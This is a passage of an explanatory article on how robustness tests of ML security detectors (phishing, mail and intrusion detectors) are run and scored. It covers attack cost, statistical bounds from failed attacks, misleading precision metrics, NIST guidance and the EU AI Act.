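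Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked more closely at a small subset of the others, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which used tricks that had been known for decades.

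This is good evidence that simple methods still work against commercial detectors, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses more advanced ones. The researchers looked only at pages the detector had classified with low confidence, and an excellent attack would have led it to classify the page as harmless with high confidence. They also couldn't tell from a finished page how its designer chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and they concede in their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can prove it yet.

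Newer field evidence doesn't settle the question. In the Gmail demonstration, the operator's own researchers sent a single file. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detectors, still relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion. It adds that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients or easily query it, and that attackers can't freely change the features of network traffic because they depend on one another. Companies have little reason to publicise successful attacks on their classifiers, so the absence of public cases doesn't mean that none have occurred.

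A defender can use a gradient attack to find weaknesses quickly, even if no real attacker ever computes a gradient. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking Magika could instead try random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best, which is slower but can lead to the same weaknesses. However, the gradient attack's success rate doesn't predict how often real attackers will succeed.

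Attacks that take little effort don't always work well. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, tested phishing detectors against 12 evasion attacks, and the realistic ones lowered performance by 3% to 10%. They describe some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks because the measured effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). That result doesn't establish immunity, because a larger experiment might detect an effect.

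### What an attack costs

Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries or the amount of computing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the attacker's working time.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 but submitted first. Both teams used only their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who can send queries freely but wants results quickly would prefer the third-place team's approach.

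In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, Meyers (2025) concludes from a survey of attacks and defences in computer vision that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attackers. He also finds that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so a job twice as large takes only about twice as long. This gives them a computing advantage over defenders, who have to train their models repeatedly.

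Meyers proposes the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, a measure that relates the time needed to train a model to how long it withstands an attack. He intends it to help operators reject weak designs before spending more on them. In later work he extends the measure to financial cost and reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

Computing time is easier to compare between designs than the vague label "robust", but it measures only part of the work an attack requires. If an attacker spends two weeks building a tool and two minutes running it, a defence that doubles the running time makes almost no difference. A defence that forces the attacker to rebuild the tool every week could make the attack unprofitable, even if each new version succeeds quickly.

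### What 300 failed attacks can establish

Suppose testers try 300 attacks on a mail filter and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the probability that 300 independent attacks all fail would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, this is about 4.9%. A success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time, so testers who see that result can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate. For *n* failed attempts, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

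The attempts have to be independent. If the testers wrote 10 messages and made 30 small variations of each, all 30 may fail for the same reason. In the worst case they have only 10 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. The fixed attack on TriShieldRAG succeeded once in 100 attempts, which would give an upper bound of just under 5%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 62% of the time.

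An attacker can also keep trying. Even if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Once a message gets through, the attacker can send it to thousands of people before the operator reacts, and it may succeed nearly 100% of the time.

Most attackers also learn from their failures. Phishers on Facebook, for example, started by sending messages with predictable subject lines. When filters caught these, the phishers added punctuation, formatting codes and images, and varied how they sent the messages. Failed attempts with the first kind of message, however many there are, don't put a bound on the success rate of the second. To simulate an attacker who learns, the operator has to let testers see the responses an attacker would see and revise their attacks. Each independent campaign then counts as one attempt,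 and few operators can run 300 campaigns.

### How scoring choices change the results

Testers can also distort results after the attack, when they decide what counts as a detection. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited detectors that look for intruders in a computer's activity log. These detectors build a graph whose nodes are programs, files and network connections, and flag unusual nodes.

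Moon and colleagues inspected the published code of nine detectors and ran four of them. One, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on a standard dataset with 357,173 nodes. ThreaTrace's precision depends heavily on which nodes the testers label as part of the attack and whether they use neighbourhood credit. This rule counts an attack node as detected if there is an alarm within two steps of it in the graph, and ignores false alarms within two steps of an attack node.

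| Source of the labels | Attack nodes | Precision of the alarms | Precision with neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 12,852 | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Orthrus, another detector | 46 | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

The 994 alarms are the same in every cell. Neighbourhood credit can turn them into more than 12,000 detections because one alarm may be close to thousands of attack nodes. The rule is partly justified because an analyst who investigates an alarm will probably look at nearby nodes. But harmless nodes are often close to attack nodes, as Moon and colleagues found when they examined another detector's false alarms. An operator who read "93.8% precision" would expect about 930 of the 994 alarms to point at the attack, but only seven do.

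In their comparison, Moon and colleagues show only that the published precision doesn't apply to the alarms an operator would receive. They don't claim to know which set of labels is right.

They also found that four of the nine programs used the correct answers from the test when choosing a model or a threshold. To measure the effect, they trained 160 models and saved each at several stages of training. Choosing the stage without the test answers lowered a summary score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.16 to 0.33, but did not change the ranking of the detectors. A buyer relying on the higher scores would therefore have chosen the best detector but expected much better results than it could deliver.

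The size of the dataset can matter as well. Several detectors raise an alarm when a node scores higher than every node in a set of harmless validation data. If harmless nodes in the test are similar to those in the validation data, the expected number of false alarms is:

number of harmless test nodes / (number of validation nodes + 1)

On 300,000 harmless test nodes, a detector would raise about 3 false alarms with 100,000 validation nodes and about 300 with 1,000. In one experiment, using only part of the validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the detector hadn't changed. An operator whose set of harmless data is smaller or less typical than the researchers' should expect more false alarms than the researchers reported.

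### Official guidance and law

In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev and colleagues report that few mitigations come with proofs, and that those that do tend to be resource-intensive or limited. Without reliable benchmarks, results are also hard to compare, because papers use different assumptions and methods. Vassilev and colleagues expect organisations to accept trade-offs between robustness, accuracy and other goals, and to manage the remaining risk in other ways.

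Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. It would not usually cover an ordinary spam filter. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and how it was measured. Where appropriate, providers must also take steps to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or require a particular attack test.

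These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### What a usable test report contains

A provider could satisfy a vague requirement with an equally vague test report. For an operator to act on the results, the report has to state:

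- **The system.** Which version the testers attacked, and whether they attacked the model alone or everything around it.
- **The attacker.** What the attacker wants, knows and can change, and whether the testers designed the attack with knowledge of the defence.
- **The effort.** The number of queries, the computing time and the hours of human work, and why the testers stopped.
- **The altered inputs.** How the testers checked that these still worked, and how many they discarded.
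- **The counts.** Numerators and denominators for clean accuracy, robust accuracy, attack success and false positives, and how many attempts were independent.
- **The choices.** Who labelled the data, what counted as a detection, and which data the testers used to choose the model and its threshold.
- **The gaps.** Which kinds of attack the testers didn't try.

A summary for the mail filter might state that two testers spent 80 hours attacking the version released on 1 March, with ordinary mail accounts and no access to the model. They wrote 300 spam messages independently of one another and checked that each still displayed its advertisement. The filter blocked all of them, so the success rate for messages written this way is below 1% at 95% confidence. In the same week, the filter blocked 12 of 10,000 legitimate messages. The testers did not try poisoning or revise blocked messages.
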